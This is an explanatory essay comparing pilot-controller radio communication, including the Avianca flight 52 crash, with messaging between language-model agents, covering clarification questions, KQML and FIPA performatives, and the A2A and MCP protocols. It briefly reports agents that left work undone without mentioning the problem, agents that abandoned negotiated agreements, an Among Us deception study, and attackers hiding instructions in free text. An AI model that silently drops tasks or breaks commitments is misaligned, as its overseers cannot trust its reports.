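A readback can reveal a misunderstanding even when the receiver is sure of the wrong meaning, because the sender checks it. Receivers ask questions only if they suspect that something is unclear, but the answers can supply facts that the sender left out. Cardosi advises pilots to ask when in doubt rather than read back a guess and hope the controller catches it. On Cardosi's tapes, pilots asked controllers to repeat all or part of a message 51 times, nearly twice as often as they made errors.

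Agents are less reliable about asking for clarification. In data from Cemri and colleagues, 7 to 12% of all failures were failures to ask about something unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for running software systems. When agents stopped without acting, some had asked a question, and others had left the work undone without mentioning the problem. They had hardly ever refused the task. Agents asked more readily when the instruction didn't name its target, since an agent that can see three possible targets has an obvious question to ask.

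How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. One model asked three times as often in its maker's own coding tool as in another tool. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggests that this is because the first tool has a specific command for questioning the user. In many chains of agents, the receiver cannot ask the sender anything.

An agent that asks for clarification more often doesn't necessarily ask at the right times. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. When clear instructions were included, it correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of cases. An agent that questioned every instruction would score 100% on the first measure, and agents with similar scores on that measure differed considerably on the second.

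*CONTRA* (2026) reports that models deciding on their own when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method that looks for disagreement among several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA instead writes programs for the different answers a question might receive, and uses the differences in what those programs do to choose which questions to ask. With four different models, it had the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions among the methods compared. The scheduler could similarly draft a booking for each reading of "with Ben". If one draft reserves Ben's time and the other doesn't, it should ask.

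### Whether asking improves the result

*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of questions between agents. The study added a separate model, the clarifier, to four existing multi-agent systems. The clarifier reads each handoff and either lets it through or asks one of the agents a short question. Across five tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, a small trained clarifier raised the systems' average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and GPT-5 as the clarifier raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

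The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model than GPT-5, so GPT-5 might have added its own knowledge through the questions. But in one comparison on a mathematics test, using GPT-4o-mini as the clarifier raised the score by 1.4 points and using GPT-5 raised it by 1.8, which suggests that most of the benefit on that test didn't depend on a stronger model. On the same test, the small trained clarifier raised the score by 1.6 points and added 8% to the running time, while GPT-5 added 29%.

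Only part of the gain can come from clearer language. Lin and colleagues also classified the errors at handoffs in 824 logs of earlier runs. Of these errors, 37% were wrong or malformed intermediate results, 29% were missing information, and 7% were tasks given to an unsuitable agent. The remaining 27%, the group closest to ambiguity, were names or pronouns that agents interpreted differently. A single question settled 58.3% of these, compared with 82.5% of the cases of missing information. An error counted as settled if the clarifier saw no need to ask again, so the true rates may be lower.

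Asking too many questions can hurt performance. When Lin and colleagues trained a clarifier without a penalty for repeated questions, it scored 2.2 points lower on a programming test, and the running time it added rose from 3% to 18%. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete software tasks, suggests that extra questions may bring in some useful facts but also fill the context with irrelevant or unusable answers, which cancels the benefit.

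Getting an answer doesn't guarantee understanding it either. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models questioned a client about 100 software projects based on real commissions before writing any code. The client was also a language model, and it answered from the full requirements. Each model then took a test on what the client wanted and, in a separate run, built the software. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the test, and its software passed every check in 67% of the projects.

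Across the nine models, test scores had a correlation of 0.89 with software quality, though more capable models may be better at both. A lost mark on the test could mean that the model never asked or that it misread the answer. The models could also check their interpretations with the client, which would confirm or correct them. Even so, GPT-6 Astra lost an eighth of the marks.

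## When the fixed phrases do not cover the situation

A language that restricts which words can be used will sooner or later lack the words for something a sender needs to say. The sender then has to use a phrase that doesn't quite fit or go outside the language. Under ICAO standards, pilots and controllers must use the fixed phrase wherever one exists. They may use plain language, meaning ordinary English or another natural language, only where no fixed phrase will serve. The standards also state that their lists of phrases are not exhaustive.

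ICAO (2010) defines plain language as the "spontaneous, creative and non-coded use" of a natural language. According to ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), it should also be clear, concise and unambiguous, like the phrases it replaces. This is hard to achieve in spontaneous speech, and speakers don't have an approved dictionary and grammar like those for writers of Simplified Technical English. Trippe and Pederson, in *Aviation English Intelligibility*, object that there is no consistent guidance on what plain English is. Speakers also can't know how much English the listener understands, so they can't tell which words are plain enough.

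### A minimum level of English

The rule works only if both people can communicate without the phrases. In 1998, after poor language skills had contributed to several accidents and incidents, ICAO's member states called for stricter requirements. Since March 2008, pilots and controllers on international routes have had to show that they can speak and understand the language they use on the radio, in both phraseology and plain language. States that weren't ready had until March 2011, and some still had serious difficulty in 2013, according to *English Language Proficiency Requirements*.

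The minimum is Level 4 on a six-level scale. Speakers at this level may lose some fluency when they move from rehearsed phrases to spontaneous speech. When something unexpected happens, they may understand more slowly or need to ask for clarification. The minimum therefore allows for difficulty in the situations that need plain language. At Level 3, which is a fail, speakers may not understand an unexpected event at all.

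*Aviation English Research Project* (Clark, 2017), a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, concludes that Level 4 isn't high enough to ensure clear communication. Clark also found reason to suspect that some candidates cheat in the exams and that others get certificates through personal contacts without taking a test. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a pilot could explain an unfamiliar problem.

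### Avianca flight 52

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), controllers had made the flight wait in the air three times, for a total of an hour and 17 minutes, because of bad weather and heavy traffic. The captain spoke limited English, and the first officer did all the talking on the radio.

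The most important exchange took place during the third wait, about 47 minutes before the crash. When a controller told the crew to expect another delay of about 20 minutes, the first officer answered "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long the flight could wait and which other airport it could use. The first officer said it could wait about five minutes and that the other airport was Boston, "but we can't do it now", because the aircraft would run out of fuel.

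A second controller was listening so that he could arrange the next stage of the flight. He phoned the approach controllers as the first officer was giving this last answer, and later said that he had missed part of it. He told them that the flight could wait only five more minutes, but not that it had asked for priority or could no longer reach Boston. They accepted the flight and handled it routinely, directing it to fly a full circle to make room for other aircraft. In the cockpit, the flight engineer said "they are giving us priority".

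The first attempt to land failed. The captain said "tell them we are in emergency", but the first officer told the tower that they would try again and that "we're running out of fuel". The tower controller said "okay" and passed the flight back to an approach controller without mentioning fuel. The first officer also told the approach controller that they were running out. The controller proposed a route that went 15 miles out before turning back, and asked whether that was "fine with you and your fuel". The first officer said "I guess so". Even after two engines had stopped, he asked only for "priority".

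The table shows what the possible expressions meant under American rules and procedures at the time.

| Expression | Meaning | Did the crew use it on the radio? |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum fuel" | Any undue delay could lead to an emergency, but the flight doesn't need priority | No |
| "Priority" | Precedence by urgency or importance | Yes |
| "Pan-Pan" | An urgent condition, which counts as an emergency | No |
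| "Mayday" or "emergency" | An emergency, for which controllers must give maximum assistance | No |

The two controllers who handled the third wait thought the flight had to leave within five minutes, either for Kennedy airport or for Boston. They cleared it to Kennedy less than a minute after the phone call began, and believed they had given it the priority the crew wanted. The crew apparently took the clearance to mean that the controllers had understood about the fuel. The clearance fitted both interpretations, so neither side had an obvious reason to ask.

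The first officer may have thought "priority" was the correct term. Boeing's bulletins told crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling", and Avianca's procedures used the word too. An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors, whom Boeing had trained, had the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. According to *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990), a news report on the investigation, a captain also said the airline didn't train crews to use specific words when they were running out of fuel.

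### Missing words or unused words

The NTSB majority listed the lack of standard terms for minimum and emergency fuel among the factors that contributed to the crash. Board member Christopher Hart dissented on this point. He argued that "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and would have conveyed the danger, and that the problem was that the pilots didn't use them.

Hart was right that a suitable word existed. The NTSB as a whole thought the crew should have declared an emergency during the third wait. But the choice may have been less obvious to the crew, who still had fuel for three quarters of an hour. "Minimum fuel" would have been too weak, since it is explicitly not a request for priority. A pilot who declared an emergency had to write a report afterwards, and the investigators considered whether fear of penalties makes pilots avoid the word. Officials said that nobody would face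 unwarranted action for declaring one. A crew that wants to say something between two fixed terms is likely to choose a word of its own.

One can also read the case as a failure of listening. Controllers told the investigators that they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "Pan, Pan, Pan" and "emergency". They had come to rely on these words so much that a true statement in plain English, "we're running out of fuel", did not alarm them. A crew can safely wait until it hears "cleared for take-off", but controllers who expect to hear "emergency" whenever there is one will treat a frightened crew that uses other words as a routine flight.

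Under the rules, controllers could decide for themselves that an emergency existed, even if the crew had not declared one, and they had to clarify confusing messages that might affect safety. The NTSB still considered their handling of the flight proper, given what they had heard. Colombia's aviation authority objected that the tower had given no special meaning to the crew's statement about fuel. Within a month of the crash, the NTSB had urged the American regulator to brief all controllers on the need to ask when a message suggests a possible emergency.

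Language was only part of the cause. The NTSB put the crew's poor fuel management first among the causes, and the flight had already used up its reserve for reaching Boston when the first officer asked for priority. After the failed landing, it may have been too late for any word to help, because the first engine stopped less than nine minutes later.

### Switching to plain language under pressure

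The Avianca crew used plain language where a fixed phrase was available, which seems to be common. *English Language Proficiency* cites a 1992 study by Mell of real radio traffic, in which 70% of the utterances that had a prescribed phrase departed from it. Both native and non-native speakers did this. Most of these deviations must have been harmless, like most of those in the IATA survey.

Communication is harder when no fixed phrase exists for the situation or the speaker is in trouble. Prinzo, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *U.S. Airline Transport Pilot International Flight Language Experiences, Report 4*, interviewed 48 pilots from four American airlines about controllers who spoke English as a foreign language. No pilot called communication extremely poor, but 31% said it was not good enough for extreme conditions, such as an emergency or avoiding bad weather. Under time pressure,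 some pilots had switched to everyday English, hoping the controller would understand it better. Controllers who weren't fully bilingual then made mistakes, and the resulting requests to repeat messages added to everyone's work.

Everyday English seems simpler to a native speaker because it takes no effort to produce, but a listener who has learned mainly the phrases loses the familiar part of the message. Trippe and Pederson cite research in which second-language speakers found conversation harder under stress or a heavy mental load. Those are also the conditions in which native speakers tend to abandon the phrases and talk faster and more colloquially. Doing so may well help two native speakers solve the problem sooner, but it may not help when one of the two is a second-language speaker.

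Slang also turns up in routine messages. American pilots often ask controllers for a "ride report", an account of how much turbulence other flights have met. There is no fixed phrase for the request, so they say things like "How's the ride sound today?" Prinzo and colleagues point out that ride reports don't exist in China, so a controller there could know every word of the question and still not know what the pilot wants. The controller who ordered the Avianca flight to make a full circle used slang too, telling the crew "I'm going to have to spin you sir". The first officer read back the heading correctly, so we can't tell from the tape whether he understood "spin". Understanding it mattered because a flight getting priority wouldn't have had to fly in a circle.

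Hamzah and Wong (2018), in *Miscommunication in Pilot-controller Interaction*, examined 30 hours of ordinary radio traffic in Malaysia, where all the controllers were non-native speakers with at least Level 4. They found 126 miscommunications. Of these, 53% were departures from procedure, such as a missing call sign or an incomplete readback, and 27% were vague, incomplete, inaccurate or overly complex instructions and requests. Unclear speech accounted for 10%, mishearing for 6% and poor English for 4%.

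Hamzah and Wong advise pilots and controllers to switch from phraseology to plain English only when the phrases are inadequate. This is sensible, but the figures don't test it, because no category separates plain language from phraseology. The largest category also includes omissions that may not have confused anyone. Even the small share for poor English is uncertain, because Hamzah and Wong use the same exchange to illustrate both a problematic request and poor English. In that exchange, a pilot asked to "orbit" (fly in a circle), and the controller replied "are you not trying". The pilot had to ask for a repeat. The controller wanted to know whether the flight would attempt a landing.

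Clark's study of incident reports to the British regulator lists non-standard phraseology, from native and non-native speakers, among the main problems. But Clark also found that British pilots and controllers underreport language problems, so the reports can't show how common these problems are. The interviews can't show this either, because they record one side's impressions and some second-hand stories. None of the three studies counts how often plain language worked, so they can't establish how much riskier it is than a fixed phrase.

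### More phrases or better English

One remedy is to add fixed phrases for unusual events. Trippe and Pederson favour this over relying on plain English. Prinzo and colleagues recommend a standard way to request a ride report, and a larger emergency vocabulary so that pilots who have said "Mayday" can also say exactly what they need. After the Avianca crash, the NTSB suggested tying a phrase to a measurable state. "Emergency low fuel" could mean, for example, that the tanks will be empty in 20 minutes. The crew would then not have to judge whether its situation was bad enough to use the phrase, and the controller would know how much time was left.

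All Clear's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* acknowledges that not every conceivable scenario can have its own phrase. People practise phrases for rare events least, and a phrase doesn't help a pilot who has forgotten it. The Avianca crew failed to use words far better known than any new phrase would be. Adding terms can also create more near-synonyms like "priority" and "emergency", which crews may confuse unless manufacturers, airlines and controllers all use the same definitions.

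The other remedy is to train people in plain language. Prinzo and colleagues also recommend this, with realistic simulations of emergencies in which pilots and controllers must use conversational English. Such training can prepare people for events nobody has foreseen, but it takes much longer than learning a phrase, and its success depends on the tests that Clark found unreliable.

Conversational skill also can't replace training in the phrases. Trippe and Pederson asked 23 pilots and 26 students who weren't pilots, all native English speakers, to repeat real transmissions from American controllers. Both groups repeated at least 95% of the words in ordinary English sentences. With the transmissions, the pilots averaged about 85% and the students about 53%. One error was hearing "climb and maintain" as "try to maintain". Fluent English was evidently not enough to follow phraseology. The experiment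 tested only routine messages and asked people to repeat them, not act on them, so it doesn't show that conversational skill is useless in an emergency.

Native speakers need different training, because their English is fluent but may be hard for others to follow. The ICAO scale does little to encourage this. It describes vocabulary at the highest level as "idiomatic", though also sensitive to the situation, and speakers at that level don't have to retake the test. Clark wants regulators to remind native speakers in particular to use standard phrases instead of plain language whenever possible. ICAO, too, says the burden of improving communication shouldn't fall only on non-native speakers.

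### Signalling that the form does not fit

"Mayday" suggests a solution that doesn't depend on a complete list of phrases. A pilot says the fixed word and can then explain the problem in plain language. The word alerts the controller to stop treating the flight as routine and find out what is wrong. The Avianca first officer described the problem but never said "Mayday". The same problem can arise between agents if their messages have fixed fields and a space for remarks. The planner could write in the remarks that Ben distrusts the backup, but a scheduler that acts only on the fields would book the migration anyway.

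An "other" field therefore gives the sender a place to write, but the text can go unread, like the second page of a data link clearance. A separate marker that the receiver must handle before acting would be safer if senders used it. They may well use it, since the coding tool's command for questions seemed to make a model ask more often.

The marker also has to be neither too burdensome nor too easy to use. If it brings extra work or blame, senders will avoid it, as pilots may avoid "emergency". If agents attach it to every message that contains a minor remark, receivers will have as little reason to heed it as controllers had to heed "priority".

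Even a remark that the first receiver reads can be lost at the next handoff. The approach controllers learned that the Avianca flight could wait only five minutes, but not why. The NTSB suggested that the crew could have asked the next controller whether he had received their low-fuel call. An agent that can reach only its immediate neighbour can't check this way, so in a longer chain each agent would have to pass on the marker and the remark together.

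## Labelling what a message is for

A performative is a label that the sender attaches to every message, including routine ones, to show what kind of message it is. A pilot who says "Mayday" does the same in an emergency, before explaining the problem. A performative would settle whether the planner's sentence about Ana and Ben is an order to book Ana's time, advice, or a report of something already arranged, but not the sentence's other ambiguities.

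### One sentence with three purposes

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that "a car is coming" can be information, a warning or a request. It is information to someone waiting for a taxi, a warning to a child standing in the road, and a request to a neighbour to move the bicycle that is blocking the drive. The words and the fact are the same, but each listener should do something different.

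Speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed, has terms for this. As Bădică and colleagues summarize it, the locution is the content of what someone says, the illocution is what the speaker intends by it, and the perlocution is its effect on the hearer. When someone shouts at the child, the illocution is a warning, and the perlocution is that the child jumps back onto the pavement.

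A performative is a label that states a message's illocution, or what the message is for. If "a car is coming" is labelled "inform", the receiver only has to note the fact. If it is labelled "request", the receiver knows that it has to do something but can't tell from the label what to do.

A list of labels may not cover every purpose. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents playing the game Among Us, uses five traditional classes of speech act: stating facts, trying to get the hearer to act, committing to an action, reporting a mental state, and changing an official status, for instance by appointing a leader. The standard list from FIPA (2002) has 22 labels, called performatives, including several kinds of statement and request, but none for a warning. A sender would have to label a warning "inform", and the receiver would have to work out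 from the content that it is urgent.

### How well a reader can infer the purpose

Labels are worth adding only if readers would sometimes misread a message's purpose without them. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, yet most people hear a request. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) explains that listeners infer this from the situation, how people usually use the words, and past experience. Two agents in the same chain may share little of this background.

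Agents sometimes write messages whose purpose is unclear. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) sorted agents' free messages into ten kinds of act. It classed "Wait before querying!" as a directive and "Can pool all observations" as an option that the sender was not urging anyone to take. Another agent could easily have read the second message as a proposal to start pooling.

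Some messages also had more than one purpose. In the study's examples, the rejection was also a directive and the acceptance was also a commitment. A FIPA message has a single performative, so its sender would have to pick the main purpose or send two messages.

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well models can identify what a message is for. The study divided agents' messages into segments with one function each. GPT-4o-mini marked segments as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgments, and Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, labelled messages again. The two models agreed 88% of the time on questions, 90% on acknowledgments and 94% on disagreements.

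Some of that agreement is due to chance. The models seem to have labelled few messages as disagreements, so two judges applying that label at random, equally often, would have agreed about 81% of the time. For questions, they would have agreed about 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.67 and 0.81.

So models can usually infer a message's purpose from its wording, but the two models disagreed about one time in eight on whether something was a question. Neither model was told what the sender had intended, and both could have made the same mistake. The four labels also didn't separate advice from orders, which is the most important distinction for the scheduler.

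### The layers of a KQML message

Researchers began putting performatives into software messages in the early 1990s. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) describes the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, developed in a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. A KQML message has a content layer, a message layer with the performative and a description of the content, and a communication layer with details such as the sender and the receiver.

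*The KQML Language*, an introduction to KQML, gives the example of a program that asks for the price of IBM shares. With the fields in a slightly different order, which makes no difference in KQML, the message is:

```
(ask-one
  :receiver stock-server
  :content (PRICE IBM ?price)
  :language LPROLOG
  :ontology NYSE-TICKS)
```

The performative "ask-one" marks the message as a question that needs one answer. The content is the question itself. The "language" field names the formal language the question is written in, and the "ontology" field names a set of definitions for terms such as PRICE.

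The software that carries KQML messages doesn't interpret their content and only needs to find where it begins and ends. The software can still tell a question from a statement and deliver each to a suitable agent.

The performative also specifies what kind of reply the sender wants. The performative "ask-one" requests a single answer, "ask-all" requests every answer in one reply, and "stream-all" requests them one by one. With "monitor", the receiver keeps sending updates as the price changes. An English question such as "What is the IBM price?" doesn't specify which of these the sender wants.

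In KQML, the planner could send its sentence as "achieve" if it wanted the scheduler to make something happen, or as "tell" if it was only stating a fact. "Tell" means that the statement is among the sender's beliefs. Finin and colleagues treat every agent as if it stored beliefs and goals, however it is actually programmed. They define the performatives mainly by what each implies about the sender, so the receiver is free to decide how to respond.

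Agents could support just a few of the performatives and add new ones. This made KQML easy to adopt, but it also produced incompatible dialects. Some developers used variants of "tell" for nearly everything, which made the label almost useless. If the scheduler receives both reports and orders as "tell", it again has to infer each message's purpose from its content.

### How FIPA defines "inform"

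FIPA tried to give every performative a precise meaning. Its companion standard on message structure, FIPA (2002), lists 13 possible fields, of which only the performative is compulsory. An agent can use "inform" to tell another agent something if it

- believes that the statement is true,
- intends the receiver to believe it too, and
- doesn't already believe that the receiver knows whether it is true.

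The formal version for a statement $\varphi$, a sender $i$ and a receiver $j$ has a precondition and an intended effect:

$$\text{Precondition: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)$$

$$\text{Intended effect: } B_j\varphi$$

Here $B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ believes either $\varphi$ or its opposite, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ is unsure but leans one way or the other. The intended effect isn't guaranteed. A receiver may conclude that the sender believes the statement and wants it believed, but whether it believes the statement too depends on how much it trusts the sender.

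These conditions rule out some useful messages. Suppose the planner has asked for a check of migration M-7, and the scheduler wants to read the name back. The scheduler can't "inform" the planner which migration it named, because it believes the planner already knows. It would have to send something the planner doesn't yet know, such as "I understood the name as M-7".

FIPA's labels are English words, but some have narrower meanings than in everyday use. "Cancel" means only that the sender no longer intends an action to happen. A sender that wants the receiver to stop has to "request" that, and the receiver may ignore the request. If the planner sends "cancel" for a rollback that is already running, a receiver that follows FIPA's definition can let it finish, while a language model that reads the word as ordinary English will probably try to stop it. As with Attempto, fixed meanings help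 only if the receiver applies them.

The standard requires every compliant agent to support one performative, "not-understood". The receiver uses it to tell the sender that it did not act on a message, and why. But the receiver has to notice the problem first, so a scheduler that is sure "it fails" refers to the copying program has no reason to use "not-understood", even if the scheduler is wrong.

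FIPA also lets agents pass a message along a chain without changing its purpose. A "propagate" message contains another complete message. The receiver acts on the inner message as if the sender had sent it directly, then forwards it to further agents under its own name. The sender can set a limit, such as fewer than five hops. An order can therefore remain an order along the whole chain, whereas in free prose an agent might pass it on as "the planner wants a rollback", which the next agent could take for background information.

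### Conditions that nobody can check

In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that an outsider can't tell whether an agent has met mental conditions like those for "inform". Singh (1999) raises the problem again, because most applications involve independent agents built in different ways, and there is no uniform method for finding out what they believe or intend.

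Suppose the scheduler informs the planner that Ana is free on Thursday, when she is actually on leave. The scheduler followed FIPA's rule if it believed what it wrote and broke the rule if it knew better, but the message is the same in both cases. A developer might be able to inspect an agent that keeps an explicit list of beliefs, but most agents, including those built on language models, have no such list. Asking a model what it believes only produces another message, which could be insincere too.

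FIPA assumes that senders are sincere. It mentions that an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information, but leaves these cases outside its standard. That makes its definitions hard to use in negotiations, where agents often have an interest in misleading each other. Even among cooperative agents, a standard does little to help find the cause of a failure if nobody can tell which agent violated the standard.

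Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. When an agent informs another of something, it becomes answerable for the truth of the statement. When it agrees to do something, it owes the other agent that action.

The difference is clearest for "agree", which FIPA defines as telling the receiver that the sender intends to act. A scheduler that agrees on Monday to book Ana and changes its mind on Tuesday has broken no condition of "agree", because it did intend to book Ana when it sent the message. With public commitments, the scheduler would still have to make the booking unless the planner released it from the commitment. Anyone with access to the messages and the calendar could check whether it had kept the commitment.

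*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) made a similar comparison for 720 negotiation games between pairs of agents. A model judged each round from what the agents had said and how they then divided their resources. One of its labels marked abandoned agreements, which had turned up in the games. Because the judge could compare the agents' words with their actions, it didn't need to determine whether they had been sincere.

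Public commitments don't make a message's content clearer. If the scheduler agrees to roll the migration back "if it fails", the two agents can still disagree about what the scheduler has committed to do. Also, no one can check a statement such as "Ben distrusts the backup" without asking Ben.

Singh (2018) later rejected standard lists of performatives altogether, arguing in *Service-Oriented Computing* that one general meaning rarely suits every application, so developers add their own undocumented layers of meaning. Singh argues that each application should instead have its own performatives, defined by commitments. For example, a scheduling system could have a "book-check" performative that obliges the scheduler to reserve both engineers by a given time. Such a label is far more specific than "request", but every new agent has to learn it.

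### The need for a shared vocabulary

A performative doesn't define the words in the content. If the planner requests that the scheduler "verify M-7", the performative shows that the scheduler has to act. But one agent may take "verify" to mean counting the customer records, and the other, looking for error messages from the copying program. In the earlier case, where the program finishes normally but 400 customers are missing, they would reach opposite conclusions.

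KQML and FIPA messages both have a field for the name of an ontology, which here means an agreed set of terms and definitions. The receiver must also have the ontology that the sender names. In FIPA's example of a "not-understood" message, an agent sends it in reply to a question whose ontology it doesn't recognize. FIPA lets senders omit the field when all the agents already share a vocabulary, which is convenient, but a new agent then has to guess which vocabulary the others use.

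A shared ontology may not be enough to determine what a description refers to. FIPA warns that the sender and receiver may interpret such expressions differently. For example, two agents could define "migration" the same way and still disagree about which one is "the latest migration".

FIPA also advises developers to use its messages within an interaction protocol, a fixed pattern of who sends what and when. For example, a protocol might require an agent to answer a request by agreeing or refusing and, if it agrees, to report success or failure later. FIPA calls working without a protocol "an extremely ambitious undertaking", since each agent would have to work out a suitable reply from the formal definitions alone. With a protocol, a program can detect a missing reply without interpreting any of the content.

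Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that arguments about formal meaning had dominated the debate and drawn attention away from these practical problems, which developers had to solve before they could build reliable systems.

### What A2A and MCP label

The protocols that language-model agents use now have many typed fields, where a program can check the kind of value entered, but these fields describe the work more than the purpose of each message. Google introduced A2A (Agent2Agent) in 2025 for messages between agents and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. Anthropic introduced MCP (the Model Context Protocol) in late 2024 to connect models with tools and data, according to *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025). In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

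A2A has changed quickly. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* was at version 0.2.1 in May 2025, and version 1.0 has since renamed its operations and task states. As the Agentic AI Foundation describes version 1.0, it standardizes four things:

- An Agent Card identifies an agent, describes its abilities, and gives its address and login method.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state, a history and results.
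- A message consists of parts, each of which is text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
- An artifact is something the task produced, such as a document.

None of these is a performative. A2A is meant for agents that can't see each other's tools, memory, model or plans, so definitions based on beliefs would suit it poorly. Task states are closer to what Singh wanted, since both agents can see them, but a state like "working" isn't a promise to finish by a certain time.

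MCP sets out how a model can find and call a tool. A server lists its tools and describes each in ordinary language. To use one, the model writes a JSON object with the tool's name and its inputs, another program runs the tool, and the result usually comes back as text. Bădică and colleagues note that developers no longer have to define a complex formal ontology, because the model interprets the descriptions. However, this makes the model's choice of tool less predictable.

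| Item | What a program can check | What usually remains free text |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card | Address and login method | What the agent is good at |
| A2A task | Identifier and state | What counts as success |
| A2A message | The kind of each part | The wording of the text parts |
| MCP tool | Name and types of input | The tool's description and any prose in the inputs |

MCP has no performatives either, but a tool call does make its purpose clear. A call to a tool named "roll_back" with the input "M-7" can't be advice or a report. It works much like one of Singh's application-specific performatives. The model still has to pick the right tool from prose descriptions, and requiring a format can itself reduce accuracy somewhat. An agent also can't use the call merely to suggest a rollback.

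*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine actively maintained protocols with some adoption. All the protocols for communication between agents could carry both free text and structured data, and kept track of the state of an exchange. Sander and colleagues expect several layered protocols to coexist in the long run, because no single protocol is likely to be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt.

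Comparisons of A2A and MCP often include ANP, the Agent Network Protocol. Its designers want agents to find each other across the internet without a central directory, using descriptions that programs can read. Sander and colleagues found that this kind of discovery was still rare. Such a description, like an Agent Card, can help the planner find a scheduler, but it can't clarify what "with Ben" means in a later message.

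### One A2A task from request to completion

Suppose the planner has found the scheduler's Agent Card and sends it the original sentence, together with two structured values. The relevant part of the message could look like this:

```
"parts": [
  { "text": "Ana should check the migration with Ben
             before Friday and roll it back if it fails." },
  { "data": { "object": "M-7",
              "deadline": "2026-12-10T23:59Z" } }
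]
```

The data part specifies which migration and which Friday the planner means, but the text part is as ambiguous as before. The scheduler opens a task, which goes through the following states.

| State | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The scheduler accepts the message as new work | The planner may only have been reporting an arrangement |
| Working | The scheduler decides that "it fails" refers to the copying program | The planner sees the state but not this decision |
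| Input required | The scheduler asks whether Ben should take part in the check | It doesn't ask about "it", because it has already found a sensible reading |
| Working | The planner says yes, and the scheduler books both engineers | The answer is free text, so the scheduler could misread it too |
| Completed | The scheduler returns the booking as an artifact | The booking has the wrong condition for a rollback |

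The "input required" state improves on chains in which the receiver can't ask the sender anything. An explainer from VIPS, an engineering school, describes how the receiving agent pauses, sends a question, waits for the answer and then resumes the same task. The task keeps its identifier, so the answer can't get attached to the wrong job. But the scheduler has to detect an ambiguity before it can ask about it, and in this example it asks about only one of two.

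"Completed" also doesn't guarantee that the task was done as intended. The scheduler has finished the task as it understood it, so the state is correct even though the booking is wrong. A program that checks only the typed fields would miss the mistake. The planner can catch it by reading the rollback condition in the artifact, but only after the scheduler has made the booking.

A safer procedure would use "input required" for a readback. The scheduler could pause every task that involves a rollback, send its draft booking and wait for approval. The planner would then see the condition before the scheduler made the booking. A2A has the states for this, but the developers of the two agents would have to agree on the rule themselves.

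A performative would have helped only in the first row of the table. Labelling the planner's sentence "request" would cut its combinations of readings from eighteen to six.

### The case for bringing performatives back

La Malfa and colleagues argue that natural language "is not a protocol". They consider it an expensive and dangerously ambiguous medium for agents, and say it causes failures that are hard to inspect or prevent. They want new standards to draw on KQML and FIPA, which separate exchanging information from making requests.

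Such labels would also make it easier for developers to monitor agents. A program could count unanswered requests, or hold every rollback request until a person approved it. With free text, another model would have to infer each message's purpose, and it would make errors like those of the two judges.

Labels might also improve security. Bădică and colleagues warn that free text gives attackers more ways to hide malicious instructions. If a document reaches the scheduler in a message labelled "inform", the scheduler could refuse to carry out any command in the document. But this rule works only if the scheduler follows it and other software prevents the attacker from choosing the label.

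La Malfa and colleagues overstate the precision of the older languages by calling them unambiguous. The performative makes a message's purpose explicit, but the rest of the precision came from formal content and a shared ontology. Putting "request" in front of the planner's English sentence labels its purpose without making the sentence itself more precise.

Bădică and colleagues also make the opposing case. They write that the older languages work only if all agents share an ontology and follow a strict protocol, and that they cope badly with anything new. Language models can discuss what a message means, clear up ambiguities and adapt their wording as they go. Developers also don't have to design a vocabulary. In their example, an agent that wants a price writes "Find out how much item 66A costs!", which is clearly a request even without a label.

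That example is easy because the imperative already shows the purpose, which isn't clear in a message like "Ana should check the migration". The argument also depends on agents noticing when they need to discuss a meaning, and in the experiments on clarification they often didn't. Still, senders can state the purpose without a formal language. The planner could write "Please book Ana's time for this" or "This is for your information only".

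Agora, one of the nine protocols in Sander and colleagues' sample, takes a middle course by letting agents agree on a format during the exchange.

### The missing experiment

Neither side has much direct evidence. Few experiments seem to have added performatives to messages between language models and measured the effect on misunderstandings. The studies of Among Us, negotiation and agents' free messages all labelled messages afterwards, for analysis. The receiving agents never saw the labels, so these studies can't show whether labels would have helped.

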